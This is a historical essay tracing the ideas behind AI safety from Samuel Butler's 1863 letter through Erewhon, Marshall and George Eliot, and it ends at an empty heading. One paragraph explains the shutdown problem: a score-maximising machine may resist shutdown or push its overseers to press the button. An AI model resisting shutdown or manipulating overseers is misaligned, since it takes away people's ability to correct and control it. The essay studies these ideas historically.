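# The term "safe AI" and the origins of AI safety, from Samuel Butler in 1863 to a recognised field

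## Three things to date: a warning, a term and a field

AI safety is the branch of research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from artificial intelligence (AI). Its researchers study whether an advanced system would pursue the goals its makers intended, how a system behaves when someone tries to trick it, which dangerous tasks it can carry out, and what laws should apply to it. Most of the institutions that employ them are young, and the term "AI safety" came into wide use only in the 2010s. But Samuel Butler, an English writer then living in New Zealand, warned in a letter to a newspaper in 1863 that machines might come to dominate the people who build them.

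People give dates more than a century apart for the start of AI safety, even though they often agree about nearly all the facts. Some date it from the earliest warning, some from the earliest use of the term, and others from the time when researchers formed a community around the problem.

### A warning, a term and a field

A warning can come before the danger has a name or a field of study. Butler had no name for his subject and no colleagues in it. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing told an audience to expect machines to take control at some stage, but he did not name the danger either.

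The term "safe AI" was in use by December 1994, when an engineer, M. G. Rodd, gave a keynote in Hong Kong titled "Safe AI – is this possible?" The keynote is listed first in the contents of *Safety, Reliability and Applications of Emerging Intelligent Control Technologies*, the proceedings that Ng and Hung (1995) edited for the International Federation of Automatic Control. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) credits its first author, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, with coining "AI Safety" in 2010, but adds in a footnote that Rodd had "Safe AI" in a title by 1995. (The second name on the byline looks like a joke about word processors.)

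Whether the footnote undermines the claim depends on whether the term has to name a field of study. "AI safety" can name one, whereas "safe AI" describes a quality that an engineer might want in a product, as in "a safe ladder". Any such date is also provisional, because it records only the earliest use found so far. A term's meaning can also change. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) describes how "AI safety" widened from worries about hypothetical superintelligent machines to include criminal misuse of existing ones.

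In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) count any recognisably cohesive community of researchers who inquire into a subject as a field. Such a community can exist under another name. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker write that before "AI Safety" caught on, the usual labels were "Machine Ethics" and "Friendly AI". "Friendly AI" was the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for advanced AI with benevolent goals. Engineers who used neither label already held conferences on computers that could hurt people. The preface to the proceedings of one such conference, *SAFECOMP '93* (1993), mentions medicine, railways and power generation.

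A field can also have a name before it has its own institutions. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) still described AI safety as a nascent community without an independent conference, whose workshops took place inside larger AI meetings. Four years later, Harding and Kirk-Giannini thought it clear that AI safety was a discipline. Time had passed, but they were also applying a different standard. They use "field" and "discipline" interchangeably, and they invite readers who reserve "discipline" for subjects with, say, their own university departments to substitute "field". It is useful to distinguish the two, using "field" for the community and "discipline" for a body of research that also has shared methods, venues, training and a literature that builds on itself.

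The choice of date matters because it affects who counts as part of the field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that a discipline's boundaries affect what its researchers read, whom they work with, and whom politicians treat as experts. If AI safety began with the control engineers of 1994, it looks like a branch of safety engineering, but if it began in 2000, when Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, those engineers become outsiders who happened to use similar words.

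### What the words mean

**Artificial intelligence.** The term dates from 1955, when McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues conjectured in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Nordland (2004) observed in *Can Artificial Intelligence Be Safe?* that the idea of machines whose behaviour seems to require intelligence is centuries older. The term is vague, and Yampolskiy and Spellchecker remark that, on the most extreme interpretation, any software with an "if statement" counts as a narrow kind of AI.

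**Safety.** Engineers have settled definitions for safety terms. Those current when Rodd gave his keynote come from *Guidelines for the inclusion of safety aspects in standards* (1990), a guide by ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies. It defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, risk as a combination of the harm's probability and severity, and safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm". It also states that "there can be no absolute safety".

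That definition involves both evaluating a risk and judging whether it is acceptable. Evaluating a risk is empirical work that estimates how often something will go wrong and how badly. Whether the risk is acceptable is a social decision, and ISO/IEC expected the answer to change as society changed. A later edition, ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), treated "acceptable" and "tolerable" as synonyms and warned that the general public misunderstands "safe" as protection from all hazards. It also advised against using the word merely as an adjective, preferring "protective helmet" to "safety helmet", which would make "safe AI" a poor term too.

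**Existential risk** is the risk of human extinction or of an equally grave and permanent loss. A disaster that killed a million people would be a catastrophe but not an existential one, because humanity would survive and recover. Burden et al. (2023), in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, use "AI existential safety" for the effort to keep AI from posing existential risks. Some research agendas cover only this effort. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), for example, leaves aside many safety and social issues that are not existential.

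**Alignment.** Burden et al. define an AI system as aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular entity, which may be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. A description of a system as aligned therefore needs to say whose values it follows. A system perfectly aligned with a poisoner would endanger everyone else, so alignment alone does not make a system safe.

### "Safe AI" in a chemical plant, and said of a cleverer machine

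The controller that opens and closes the cooling valve on a heat-producing chemical reactor might contain a neural network, a program that learns its responses from examples instead of following written rules. Ng and Hung, summarising the concern behind the Hong Kong workshop, say that engineers find it difficult to analyse and predict how a whole system with such a controller will behave under unexpected conditions.

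An engineer following the ISO/IEC procedure would first list the hazards, such as overheating, a burst vessel or a release of toxic gas. The engineer would then estimate how likely each is to injure somebody, and how badly, and compare the result with the level of risk that society accepts. If the risk is too high, ISO/IEC say the designer should first remove the hazard where possible, for instance by keeping less of the chemical in the vessel. The designer should then add guards, such as a relief valve or a separate cut-off that stops the feed whatever the network does. Instructions to the operators come last, because people might not follow them.

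Some risk always remains after this. The controller is "safe AI" if that risk is acceptable, so the network can make a fair number of mistakes as long as the cut-off works. The phrase is still used in this sense. *Safe AI* (2022) proposes an engineering framework for reducing uncertainty about learning systems until confidence in their safe behaviour reaches "tolerable levels".

Now apply the same two words to a machine much cleverer than its makers. I. J. Good, a British statistician, imagined one in 1965 that could design still better machines, and so leave human intelligence far behind. The formula for risk still applies on paper. In its simplest form it is a multiplication:

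expected harm = probability of the accident × severity of the accident

Suppose an accident has a one in ten thousand chance of happening in a given year. If the accident is a burst vessel that kills two workers, the expected toll is 0.0002 deaths a year, which a regulator might well accept. If it kills all eight billion people alive, the expected toll is 800,000 deaths a year, and that figure doesn't account for there being nobody left to learn from the mistake.

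In principle, the engineers' framework can handle a worse outcome by lowering the probability that society should accept. In practice, somebody has to estimate the probability, and the usual ways of doing so are missing. ISO/IEC allow an engineer to evaluate a risk by comparison with similar products, but there are none. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker add that a developer could not sensibly release a superintelligent program to volunteers and wait for bug reports, because a single failure might leave no chance of recovery. They conclude that safety for such a machine would require zero failures, which the engineers' framework never did, and that no security system achieves this. By their definition, safe AI of this kind may therefore be impossible.

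The safeguards differ too. In a plant, an emergency stop button cuts the power. Burden et al. describe an argument by Nate Soares and colleagues about a machine that picks whatever action scores highest on a numerical measure of success. If a shutdown scores too low, the machine has a reason to resist it. If a shutdown scores too high, the machine has a reason to make its overseers press the button. If the designers balance the scores exactly, so that the machine is indifferent to shutdown, it has a reason to take large gambles and force a shutdown whenever the outcome is anything short of the best. The argument assumes that the machine maximises a score, and Burden et al. note that human beings, at least, do not obviously work that way. But it does show why the stop button, routine in a plant, became a research problem for people thinking about this other kind of machine.

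The 1990 definition has a further gap because it counts only physical injury and damage to health or property as harm. If machines made every important decision while people stayed healthy and kept their belongings, nobody would have been harmed in that sense, but many people who now worry about AI would see this as the outcome they feared.

### Reading the present into the past

Readers who know the later debate will easily read it into earlier texts, a habit historians call presentism. A reader today may take the title "Safe AI – is this possible?" for an early remark about superintelligence, but the paper comes from a workshop on industrial controllers.

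Careful authors do this too. Burden et al. open their history with Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics and Butler's letter, as echoes of an old fear that creations will turn against their makers. They call the alignment problem a refinement of those concerns. That is reasonable as a description of the fear but can mislead about the problem, since Shelley wrote about a creature whose maker abandons him, and did not ask how to specify a machine's values. A few lines later they quote Turing's admission, in his 1950 paper on machine intelligence, that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views. Those views were about whether machines could think, but readers of a chapter on existential safety will naturally assume they were about danger.

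The 1955 Dartmouth proposal discusses self-improving machines with no hint of alarm. McCarthy and colleagues listed "self-improvement" among their topics, thought that a truly intelligent machine would probably engage in it, and considered it an interesting subject "worth further study". This, too, is easy to misread as a warning, because readers familiar with Good's later work associate self-improving machines with the start of a runaway process.

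A later paper can quote a warning accurately but place it in a different context. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) quotes the computer scientists Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, who argued in 1994 that society would reject autonomous agents unless there were credible means of making them safe. The quotation is apt, but it follows a sentence about autonomous vehicles, trading systems and weapons, whereas Weld and Etzioni's examples were programs that carried out commands on a computer.

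It would be just as wrong to assume that an old author had nothing to say on a subject merely because he didn't use the modern word for it. Good did not use the word "alignment", but he wrote that the first such machine would be humanity's last necessary invention only if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", which a later reader can reasonably find relevant.

For every text from Butler onwards, this report therefore describes what the author wrote, in the author's own terms, and separately what later readers saw in it. Where the two differ, the author gets credit only for what they wrote. The later reading is still evidence of what those readers believed at the time.

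The dates that come up most often are these:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1863 | Samuel Butler publishes his letter "Darwin among the Machines". |
| 1951 | Alan Turing gives the lecture "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory". |
| 1960 | The mathematician Norbert Wiener publishes "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation". |
| 1965 | I. J. Good publishes "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". |
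| 1994 | M. G. Rodd gives his keynote on "safe AI"; Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni publish "The First Law of Robotics". |
| 2000 | Eliezer Yudkowsky founds the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. |
| 2014 to 2016 | The philosopher Nick Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* (2014); Dario Amodei and colleagues publish "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016). |

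## Samuel Butler's argument for machine supremacy

Samuel Butler (1835–1902) wrote his 1863 letter while farming sheep in New Zealand. He was a Cambridge graduate and a clergyman's son who could not in good conscience take holy orders. He wanted to become a painter instead, but his father objected, so he emigrated. By late 1860 he had a sheep run, Mesopotamia Station, about 90 miles from Christchurch. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of nineteenth-century ideas about machines that reproduce and evolve, adds that he spent much of his time in the town and contributed to its newspaper, *The Press*.

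Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859) argued that animals and plants vary slightly, that those whose variations help them survive leave more offspring, and that species change as these small advantages build up. Butler read the book soon after he arrived in New Zealand and defended it in an anonymous dialogue, which *The Press* printed in December 1862. A copy reached Darwin, who recommended it to a magazine editor for giving "so clear and accurate a view" of his theory. A critic in *The Press* compared the theory to an old tune on a barrel organ. Butler replied under the initials A. M., and the correspondence, reprinted in his *Canterbury Pieces* (1914), continued until 22 June 1863.

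On 13 June, before that quarrel had ended, *The Press* printed a letter headed "Darwin among the Machines". Its author signed himself "Cellarius", which Primrose (1960) explains in *Butler and Mesopotamia* as a Latin form of Butler's name. Cambridge University Library holds a copy of the letter among Darwin's papers, so Darwin may have known it too.

### The argument of the letter

The letter rambles and is full of jokes, but it contains an argument. Stripped of the jokes, the case that Butler, in *Darwin Among the Machines*, puts forward has four premises:

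1. Machines improve far faster than living things. The first machine was the lever, and its descendants include the engines of the *Great Eastern*, the giant steamship of the day. Animals and plants have made slow progress by comparison.
2. Usefulness to people does for machines what natural selection does for animals. People keep and improve the machines that serve them and abandon the rest. Butler thought that watches might one day drive clocks to extinction.
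3. People keep giving machines more power to regulate themselves, and this power "will be to them what intellect has been to the human race".
4. Machines absorb more and more human effort. Every day more people spend their lives tending them or developing them.

Butler concluded that machines would one day hold "the real supremacy over the world and its inhabitants", and that only the date was uncertain. Much later, Luke Muehlhauser called this "machine supremacy" in his timeline of ideas about AI risk.

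Butler called for "war to the death" against the machines. He wanted people to destroy every one, without exception, and return to the primeval condition of the race. He expected readers to object that this was impossible. He ended the letter by arguing that people should start at once if they still could, because being unable to destroy the machines would mean that they were already enslaved and had accepted it without complaint.

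### How well the premises hold up

Butler later reworked the letter into *The Book of the Machines* (1872), three chapters of his novel *Erewhon*. The novel's narrator discovers a country whose people destroyed most of their machines long ago, and he translates the treatise that persuaded them to do it. In the treatise, Butler often argues for claims he only asserts in the letter, so it is fair to assess the two together.

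The treatise illustrates the speed of machine progress by supposing that conscious beings have existed for twenty million years and comparing that span with what machines have done in the last thousand. If the twenty million years were a single day, those thousand years would be roughly its last four seconds. The comparison is vivid, but it isn't clear what is being measured, since a steamship and a sheep have no common scale of improvement. The speed that impressed Butler was also the speed of human invention, because engineers redesigned the steam engine and the engine contributed nothing to the work. Still, his argument needs only the premise that machines change faster than human bodies and brains do, which is hard to deny. The treatise also considers whether people might keep up, with children one day learning the differential calculus from their nurses as they now learn to speak, but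 calls this improbable.

The claim about usefulness is a bigger problem for Butler's argument. A sheep farmer knows that selective breeding produces more wool and quieter animals, and that it doesn't give the sheep control of the farm. Selecting machines for their usefulness to people ought likewise to produce machines that stay useful to people. Butler doesn't answer this objection in the letter, but he does in *Erewhon*, in a passage quoted in *Babbage Meets Darwin*, where the treatise accuses machines of having "preyed upon man's grovelling preference for his material over his spiritual interests". People come to need a very useful machine. Each purchase makes sense to the buyer, but together the purchases create a dependence that nobody chose. This is a much better argument than the one in the letter, partly because it doesn't require machines to want anything.

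Butler names no self-regulating device in his letter, but the obvious example for a reader in 1863 was the governor on a steam engine. Two weights spin with the engine, and when it runs too fast they swing outwards and partly close the steam valve. The engine then holds its speed with nobody watching, but an engineer chose that speed. A human intellect can ask whether the engine should be running at all, and Butler gives no reason to think that more and better governors would give a machine that ability.

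The treatise argues that machines could become conscious. An observer of the early Earth, a hot ball with a cooling crust, would have been sure that nothing conscious could ever come from it, and would have been wrong. A plant that closes on a fly but ignores a raindrop seems to know its own interest, and a potato in a dark cellar sends its shoots towards the window. If such behaviour involves some consciousness, the more advanced machines may have the beginnings of it too. If it involves none, then conscious humans descended from things without consciousness, and conscious machines could descend from today's unconscious ones in the same way.

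This shows at most that machine minds are possible, not that they are likely or how soon they might come. The treatise claims no more than that. It says there is "no security" against machines becoming conscious, whereas Butler's letter had declared that no truly philosophical mind could doubt their coming supremacy. Over the nine years between the two, his prophecy became a case for precaution. The Erewhonian writer fears how quickly machines are changing, rather than any existing machine. He wants people to curb that change while they still can, even if that means destroying advanced machines that he admits are harmless in themselves. Unlike a safety engineer, he bases his case on a trend and identifies no particular hazard.

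The treatise also considers whether machines could be trusted morally. Some people, its author writes, will say that humanity's moral influence will be enough to rule the machines, but he doubts that it could "ever be safe to repose much trust" in a machine's morals. He uses "safe" in its everyday sense and doesn't go on to ask how anyone might give a machine a better moral sense, but he was doubting the morals of a future machine more than a century before M. G. Rodd's keynote on "safe AI".

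The premise about human labour has a simpler problem, which is that a stoker who shovels coal into a mill engine works for the mill's owner. He may feel like a slave to the engine, but it is the owner who can dismiss him, and the engine has no power over either of them.

That confusion also weakens the closing dilemma. People can't give up farming either, but that doesn't mean wheat rules them. Butler says the dependence is mutual and that the machines would be as badly off without people as people would be without animals, "or even worse". The dilemma still supports the narrower point that once people can't do without a technology, they lose the option of abandoning it if it turns out badly. This may sound like an early version of the modern stop button problem, but in that problem the machine has a reason to resist. Butler's machines do nothing to prevent their own destruction, and the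 obstacle is that people need them.

### The objection that machines do not breed

Butler himself raised the main objection to treating machines as a new kingdom of life, which is that natural selection works on things that reproduce, and machines in 1863 did not. He wrote that until machines develop reproductive organs "in a manner which we are hardly yet able to conceive", they depend entirely on people for the survival of their kind.

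He is inconsistent about how long that would last. In one parenthesis he says that the breeding of machines will always remain in human hands. A few lines later he allows that machines may eventually develop reproductive organs, because people have an interest in giving them some, and notes that machinery already helps to make machinery. He then changes the subject with a joke about the courtship of steam engines.

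*Erewhon* contains a proper reply to the objection that machines cannot reproduce. It defines a reproductive system as any system that gets a thing reproduced, even if the system extends beyond one body. Red clover can't set seed until a bee has carried its pollen, but nobody says that clover has no reproductive system. Most ants in a colony never breed, yet the colony produces more ants. On this view, it is a mistake to look for one engine that gives birth to another. The treatise compares a complicated machine to "a city or society" and argues that machines systematically produce most other machines. Lathes cut the parts of steam engines, steam engines power the factories that make lathes, and people carry things between them, as bees carry pollen between clover flowers.

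The reply defeats the objection that each machine would have to copy itself. *Babbage Meets Darwin* treats it as an advance on the letter because it moves the question from the single machine to the whole population of machines. But the comparison with bees leaves out the control people have over machines. Bees can't agree to stop visiting clover and don't design it, whereas people design their machines and could in principle agree to stop building them, so they can reject any generation of machines.

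Butler would answer that they won't use it. The treatise points to the incalculable labour, time and thought that people spend on making machines breed better and better, because they believe it is in their interest. The argument about reproduction therefore becomes an argument about whether people can collectively refuse something that benefits each of them individually. That is a real problem, but Butler illustrates it more than he argues for it. The Erewhonians do manage to refuse, after all, and the narrator finds them living without most of their machines.

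### Livestock, and why "existential risk" fits badly

Butler predicted that machines would rule people rather than exterminate them. He wrote that people would become to machines "what the horse and the dog are to man". They would continue to exist, would even improve, and would probably be better off under the machines' beneficent rule than in their present wild state. He also expected the machines to be morally admirable, without envy, greed or ambition, and people to look up to them.

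Butler expects machines to treat people kindly because they will need human help. People treat their horses, dogs, cattle and sheep well on the whole for the same reason. Machines can't eat people as people eat sheep, but they will need people to feed them, mend them, bury their dead and deliver their young. If machines ever learned to breed and repair themselves, they would no longer need people, and this argument for kind treatment would fail. Butler mentions the possibility of machine reproduction a few sentences later but never draws that conclusion. People's need for horses did fall when lorries and tractors took over their work, and farmers and carriers stopped keeping most of them.

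Butler's 1863 letter describes people who lose supremacy to machines but stay healthy, well fed and fairly content. This is not extinction. It could be an existential risk only in the wider sense of an equally grave and permanent loss, and only if losing supremacy is itself a disaster for people who live this well. Butler calls life under the machines an improvement, yet he demands war to the death to prevent it. These positions are consistent only if being ruled is an evil in itself, however gentle the ruler, and he never says so outright. The engineers' definition of safety leaves out this loss of supremacy.

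*Erewhon* is gloomier. The treatise suggests that machines might make everyone's powers so equal that physical weakness would no longer matter, and that the human body could then degenerate until it became "purely rudimentary". This decline would come from comfort, but a later writer could build an extinction story from Butler's ideas by giving the machines their own means of reproduction and removing their need for us. George Eliot came close to doing so in 1879, but that story should not be credited to Butler.

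### Machines as limbs

*The Press* published a very different article by Butler on 29 July 1865. By then he was back in England, studying painting. The article is called "Lucubratio Ebria", which means something like "drunken night-thoughts", and it opens with a glass of hot whisky and water. In it he attacks his own letter. It is a mistake, he writes, to follow "a previous correspondent of this paper" in treating machines as creatures with identities of their own and expecting them to triumph over mankind. (He doesn't mention who the correspondent was.)

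On this view, machines are extra limbs. An ape that picked up a stick had lengthened its arm, and its descendants learned to walk upright by carrying sticks. Since then people have added organs to their bodies by deliberate invention, which no other animal does. An umbrella is an organ for keeping the rain off, a pocket-book is a memory, and a railway train is a "seven-leagued foot" that five hundred people can own at once. Butler calls the resulting creature a "vertebrate machinate mammal". The rapid progress of machinery, which had alarmed Cellarius, now looks like good news because it is the progress of the human body.

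If machines are limbs, the worry changes, because some people have many more limbs than others. Butler suggests, deadpan, that the main varieties of the human race are now the rich and the poor, and that the Rothschilds, the banking family, are the most astonishing organisms yet seen. In his view, a man who can command a thousand horsepower is a different sort of being from a man who commands one. He doesn't develop this into a warning, and he partly retracts it in the next paragraph. But it points to a danger absent from the 1863 letter, that machines might give a few people power over everyone else even if the machines never disobey anyone.

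Which of the two pictures is right depends largely on how far a machine regulates itself, a capacity Butler had mentioned in 1863. An umbrella does not regulate itself at all, so "limb" suits it well. The more a device does on its own, the less it resembles an arm, and "Lucubratio Ebria" leaves out such devices.

Butler published both an argument for machine supremacy and an attack on it in July 1865, so he had not simply abandoned his 1863 view by then. "The Mechanical Creation" appeared in the London paper *The Reasoner* on 1 July, four weeks before "Lucubratio Ebria" appeared in Christchurch. In his *Preface to the Revised Edition* of *Erewhon* (1901), Butler describes "The Mechanical Creation" as the 1863 letter, rewritten and enlarged. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, following the historian Bruce Mazlish, adds that he had written "Lucubratio Ebria" first. He therefore attacked the letter before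 expanding it.

Butler may have written yet another piece. In 1901 he recalled that a second article on machines, written "from a different point of view", had appeared in *The Press* shortly after the first. The description fits "Lucubratio Ebria", although that appeared two years after the first article, and Butler was recalling events from more than thirty years earlier. When Primrose asked *The Press* about this article in 1960, the newspaper replied that Joseph Jones, who had written a book on Butler's New Zealand years, thought Butler had probably written another letter, "From Our Mad Correspondent", of 15 September 1863.

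*Erewhon* includes both theories. The three machine chapters grew mainly out of "The Mechanical Creation", but in the 1901 preface Butler traces several pages of the novel to the second article, with its rival view of machines. He liked both arguments and kept them, rather than really changing his mind from one to the other.

### Whether he meant it

Reviewers of *Erewhon* took the machine chapters as an attempt to make Darwin's theory look absurd. Butler denied this in the *Preface to Second Edition*, dated June 1872, replying that few things would be more distasteful to him than laughing at Darwin. He called the chapters an example of "the specious misuse of analogy" and expressed surprise that no reviewer had recognised the book he was aiming at. He would not name it in print, but in a letter to Darwin he identified it as *The Analogy of Religion*, a defence of Christianity that Bishop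 Joseph Butler had published in 1736.

If that is the whole story, the treatise is a parody of bad reasoning. On this reading, Butler, who is supposed to have been the first to warn of machine supremacy, was showing how a clever analogy can lead to a ridiculous conclusion and was not asking readers to accept that conclusion.

Butler's explanation in the preface may not be the whole story. He admired Darwin, had just learned that the public thought he was mocking him, and badly wanted to name a different target. Moreover, the preface concerns the novel, and his intentions in 1872 may have differed from those in 1863. In 1901 Butler himself wrote that he was not particularly proud of the preface, and that a new author whose head success has turned "is not to be trusted with a preface".

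Butler's habits as a writer make the question harder. During the quarrel over Darwin's theory, he answered his critic as "A. M." and called the original dialogue rash and partisan. Readers could not have known that he had written the dialogue himself. He told Darwin in 1865 that he had "assumed another character" for the purpose. E. M. Forster, who learned from him, praised him for mixing the actual and the impossible until the reader can't tell them apart. Butler also took care over his comic writing. Henry Festing Jones, who reprinted Butler's *Darwin among the Machines* in the *Note-Books*, also printed a letter in which Butler says he weighed nearly every sentence of "Lucubratio Ebria" and wrote it "upon tea, not upon whiskey".

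Scholars disagree about Butler's intentions. *Babbage Meets Darwin* reports a dispute over whether he meant to support Darwin or criticise him. The paper assumes that the treatise in *Erewhon* represents his own thinking because the treatise grew out of his earlier essays. This assumption goes too far, since one of those essays contradicts the treatise. Herbert Sussman, a scholar of Victorian literature, thinks the idea of evolving machines was whimsical but that Butler may have been genuinely interested in whether living things are a kind of mechanism. Louis Flaccus called the machine chapters a mixture of fun, satire and thoughtful speculation.

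Something like Sussman's view fits the evidence best. The theory Butler publicly stood by began with the rival view of machines. It led him to his book *Life and Habit* (1877), and he still thought it "quite sound" in 1901. He made no comparable claim for machine supremacy in either of his prefaces. When Darwin asked about his plans in 1865, about two months after the second of that year's machine essays, Butler answered that his study was art and that anything else he did was "only by-play". But he rewrote the machine argument twice over nine years and improved it each time, which suggests that he didn't mean it only as a joke.

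Butler's first readers enjoyed *Erewhon* as comedy. The publishers Chapman & Hall had turned the book down because their reader thought it a philosophical work that few people would buy. Another firm, Trübner, published it anonymously in March 1872, and the first edition sold in about three weeks, helped by good reviews in the *Pall Mall Gazette* and the *Spectator*. Many people took it for a sequel to Edward Bulwer-Lytton's popular novel *The Coming Race*, and sales fell by 90 per cent when Butler was revealed as the author two months later. In 1873 a reviewer in the *Otago Witness*, a New Zealand newspaper, thought it the best English satire since *Gulliver's Travels*. When *The Press* reprinted *Darwin Among the Machines* in 1935, it called the letter the most notable of Butler's contributions, but the reprint lacks the passage in which he says that people are creating their own successors.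 Alan Turing, who cited *Erewhon* in 1951, is an early example of a reader who used Butler's idea as a serious forecast.

### Whether he was first

Most of the separate ideas in the letter are older than 1863. In 1844 Benjamin Disraeli, the novelist and future prime minister, described the factories of Manchester in *Coningsby*. His narrator asks why anyone should say that a machine is not alive, when it breathes, moves and has a voice. He finds it stranger still to watch "machines making machines", a sight that fills the mind with "curious, and even awful, speculation". Disraeli offers no theory of how machines change and makes no forecast.

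Three years later an American religious paper, *The Primitive Expounder*, commented on a new calculating machine. The writer thought it would do harm in schools, and wondered whether such machines, once perfected, might think of a way to fix their own defects and produce ideas beyond human understanding. The remark is only a sentence or so long, but it includes an idea missing from Butler's letter, in which people make all the improvements. A machine that corrects its own faults is closer to what I. J. Good described in 1965.

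The comparison between machines and evolving species also predates Butler. In July 1860 the botanist Asa Gray, a friend of Darwin's, used boats to explain natural selection to readers of *The Atlantic*. People sometimes alter a boat by giving it a new rig or rudder. If boats could breed, Gray argued, they would pass these variations on, people would choose the best sorts for each use, and the original boat would develop into the scow, the skiff and the sloop while the intermediate types died out. *Babbage Meets Darwin* calls this perhaps the first published analogy between biological evolution and the evolution of technology. Butler doesn't mention Gray and may not have read him. Gray used the analogy to make Darwin's theory easier to believe, not to predict how boats would develop.

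Butler's fear of a rival race has a precedent in Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818). Victor Frankenstein stops making a companion for his creature because the pair might have children, and "a race of devils" might threaten mankind's existence. Like Butler, he worries about reproduction, and he acts before the danger exists. But his creature is a living being, and nothing in the novel suggests that it is part of a general trend.

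On the evidence found so far, Butler seems to have been the first to combine these ideas. He took the comparison with natural selection, extended it into the future, and used it to forecast who would rule the Earth and to propose what to do. An earlier text that combines them may still turn up in another newspaper.

In March 1863, defending Darwin against the charge that others had already said it all, Butler distinguished a speculation from a theory. He compared speculating to seeing something from a high place, too far away to make out clearly, and having a theory to looking at it until one is sure what it is. By that test, the letter he published three months later is a speculation. He more or less admitted this in the letter, apologising for knowing too little about natural history or machinery and offering the subject to the Philosophical Society as a "field for investigation". He had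 in mind a natural history of machines that would sort them into genera and species, trace the links between them, and record useless leftovers such as the little knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe. Because he proposed to destroy all machines, this work did not include research into making them safer.

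## Machines that replace or smother their makers, 1867 to 1947

Butler's letter of 1863 and his novel *Erewhon* mix several fears about machines. Other writers developed them over the next eighty years, and four distinct ideas appear in their work. Machines might evolve until they replace people. People might depend on machines so heavily that their bodies and minds decay. Machines might revolt against their masters. And a machine might do harm by carrying out its instructions. These dangers have different causes, though people often treat them as a single fear that "the machines will take over". A safeguard against one may therefore do nothing about another. For example, leaving anger out of a robot's design might prevent a revolt, but it wouldn't help people who had forgotten how to feed themselves.

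### Marshall's learning machine

In 1867 Alfred Marshall, later one of the founders of neoclassical economics, was a young fellow of St John's College, Cambridge, and cared more about philosophy than economics. He wanted to know how much of the mind mechanism alone could explain, and wrote four papers on such questions for the Grote Club, a university discussion society. The third, "Ye Machine", describes a device that senses its surroundings and acts on them. *Babbage Meets Darwin* quotes the main passages.

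The machine's brain is a large collection of wheels. When two wheels turn together, the machine connects them with a loose band. If one then turns alone, the band drags the other round with it, or slips if something resists. Each time the two turn together again, the band tightens. If one wheel turns when the machine sees a flame and another when it feels heat, then after enough flames, the sight of a flame alone will turn the heat wheel. Psychologists would now call this associative learning. Marshall thought such a machine could also learn from the good or bad results of its actions. He then added a second layer of machinery, the "Cerebrum", to let it work through a sequence of future events before they happened.

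He also supposed that the machine might make others like itself. The copies would vary slightly by accident, and those best suited to their surroundings would find fuel most easily and run longest. Natural selection, he wrote, "would thus be in full operation".

Marshall's idea fills a gap in Butler's argument. Butler's machines survive because people find them useful, which ought to keep them useful. Marshall's machines survive by keeping themselves supplied, without anyone selecting them, so selection favours whatever keeps a machine running, whether or not it suits people. Marshall imagined a very powerful machine that might discover laws unknown to science and dig for its own coal in places where nobody had heard of any.

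None of this alarmed him. He thought selection might give the machines a capacity for cooperation, strong sympathies and a moral character. Although he described a mechanism by which machines could replace people, *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) points out that he was proposing a model of learning and intelligent behaviour, not predicting humanity's future. His audience was tiny, though it included the philosopher Henry Sidgwick and the logician John Venn, and nobody published the papers until 1994.

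### Eliot's planet of unconscious machines

George Eliot's last book, *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879), is a set of essays by an imaginary scholar. In the penultimate chapter, "Shadows of the Coming Race", Theophrastus argues with his friend Trost, whose name is German for "consolation". Trost looks forward to a time when machines do all the unpleasant work, but Theophrastus worries about the people who are fit only for that work.

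Theophrastus's examples were real machines. One weighed gold sovereigns at the Bank of England and rejected the light ones. Small (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reports that it had been in regular use since 1866. Another was a machine "for drawing the right conclusion", which *George Eliot among the Machines* (2024) identifies as William Jevons's "Logical Piano", a keyboard device that worked out what followed from a set of premises. Theophrastus expects a later model to find true premises as well.

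Trost replies that machines are only extensions of the human body. People build them, feed them and interpret their results, so "when we cease, they cease". Butler had taken much the same view in "Lucubratio Ebria". Theophrastus answers that machines need less attention as they improve, as Trost himself has said. If the need keeps shrinking, it may disappear. A machine might then find its own materials, repair itself and finally reproduce, either because someone designed it to or because an invention had effects its inventor didn't foresee.

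Natural selection would then drive people out, he argues. Idleness would already have left most of them "pale, pulpy, and cretinous" and unable to compete. The few remaining thinkers would have worn out their nerves trying to follow what the machines were revealing.

The machines would bear people no ill will, because they would have no feelings of any kind. Theophrastus thinks consciousness is an "idle parasite" that contributes nothing to the work, and he imagines a parliament of machines in which one honourable member discharges an electric current into another "entirely without animosity". The planet would be full of activity as intricate as human language, with "no consciousness there even to enjoy the silence". Theophrastus describes human extinction, followed by a world in which nothing matters to anyone, whereas in Butler's letter people lose their supremacy but live on in comfort.

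Theophrastus's argument is weaker than his imagery. He asks Trost to show why such machines should not appear one day, which shifts the burden of proof, and then concludes that they "must" drive people out. Small likewise objects that he moves too quickly from unknowable processes to emphatic conclusions. Trost makes the good reply that the machines' results would give human minds more to think about than they could ever exhaust. Theophrastus doesn't refute this, but compares himself to an experienced carp and pleads the feebleness of his own mind.

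Eliot deserves credit for stating the possibility clearly, but the chapter is poor evidence that she expected it, and she may not have believed any of it. Small reads the chapter as a parody of both speakers and of the overheated way people argue about the future. Theophrastus says of his premises that "nobody really holds them". In a letter to Darwin of 11 May 1872, Butler had similarly called the theory in his machine chapters "obviously absurd".

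### Whether Eliot borrowed from Butler

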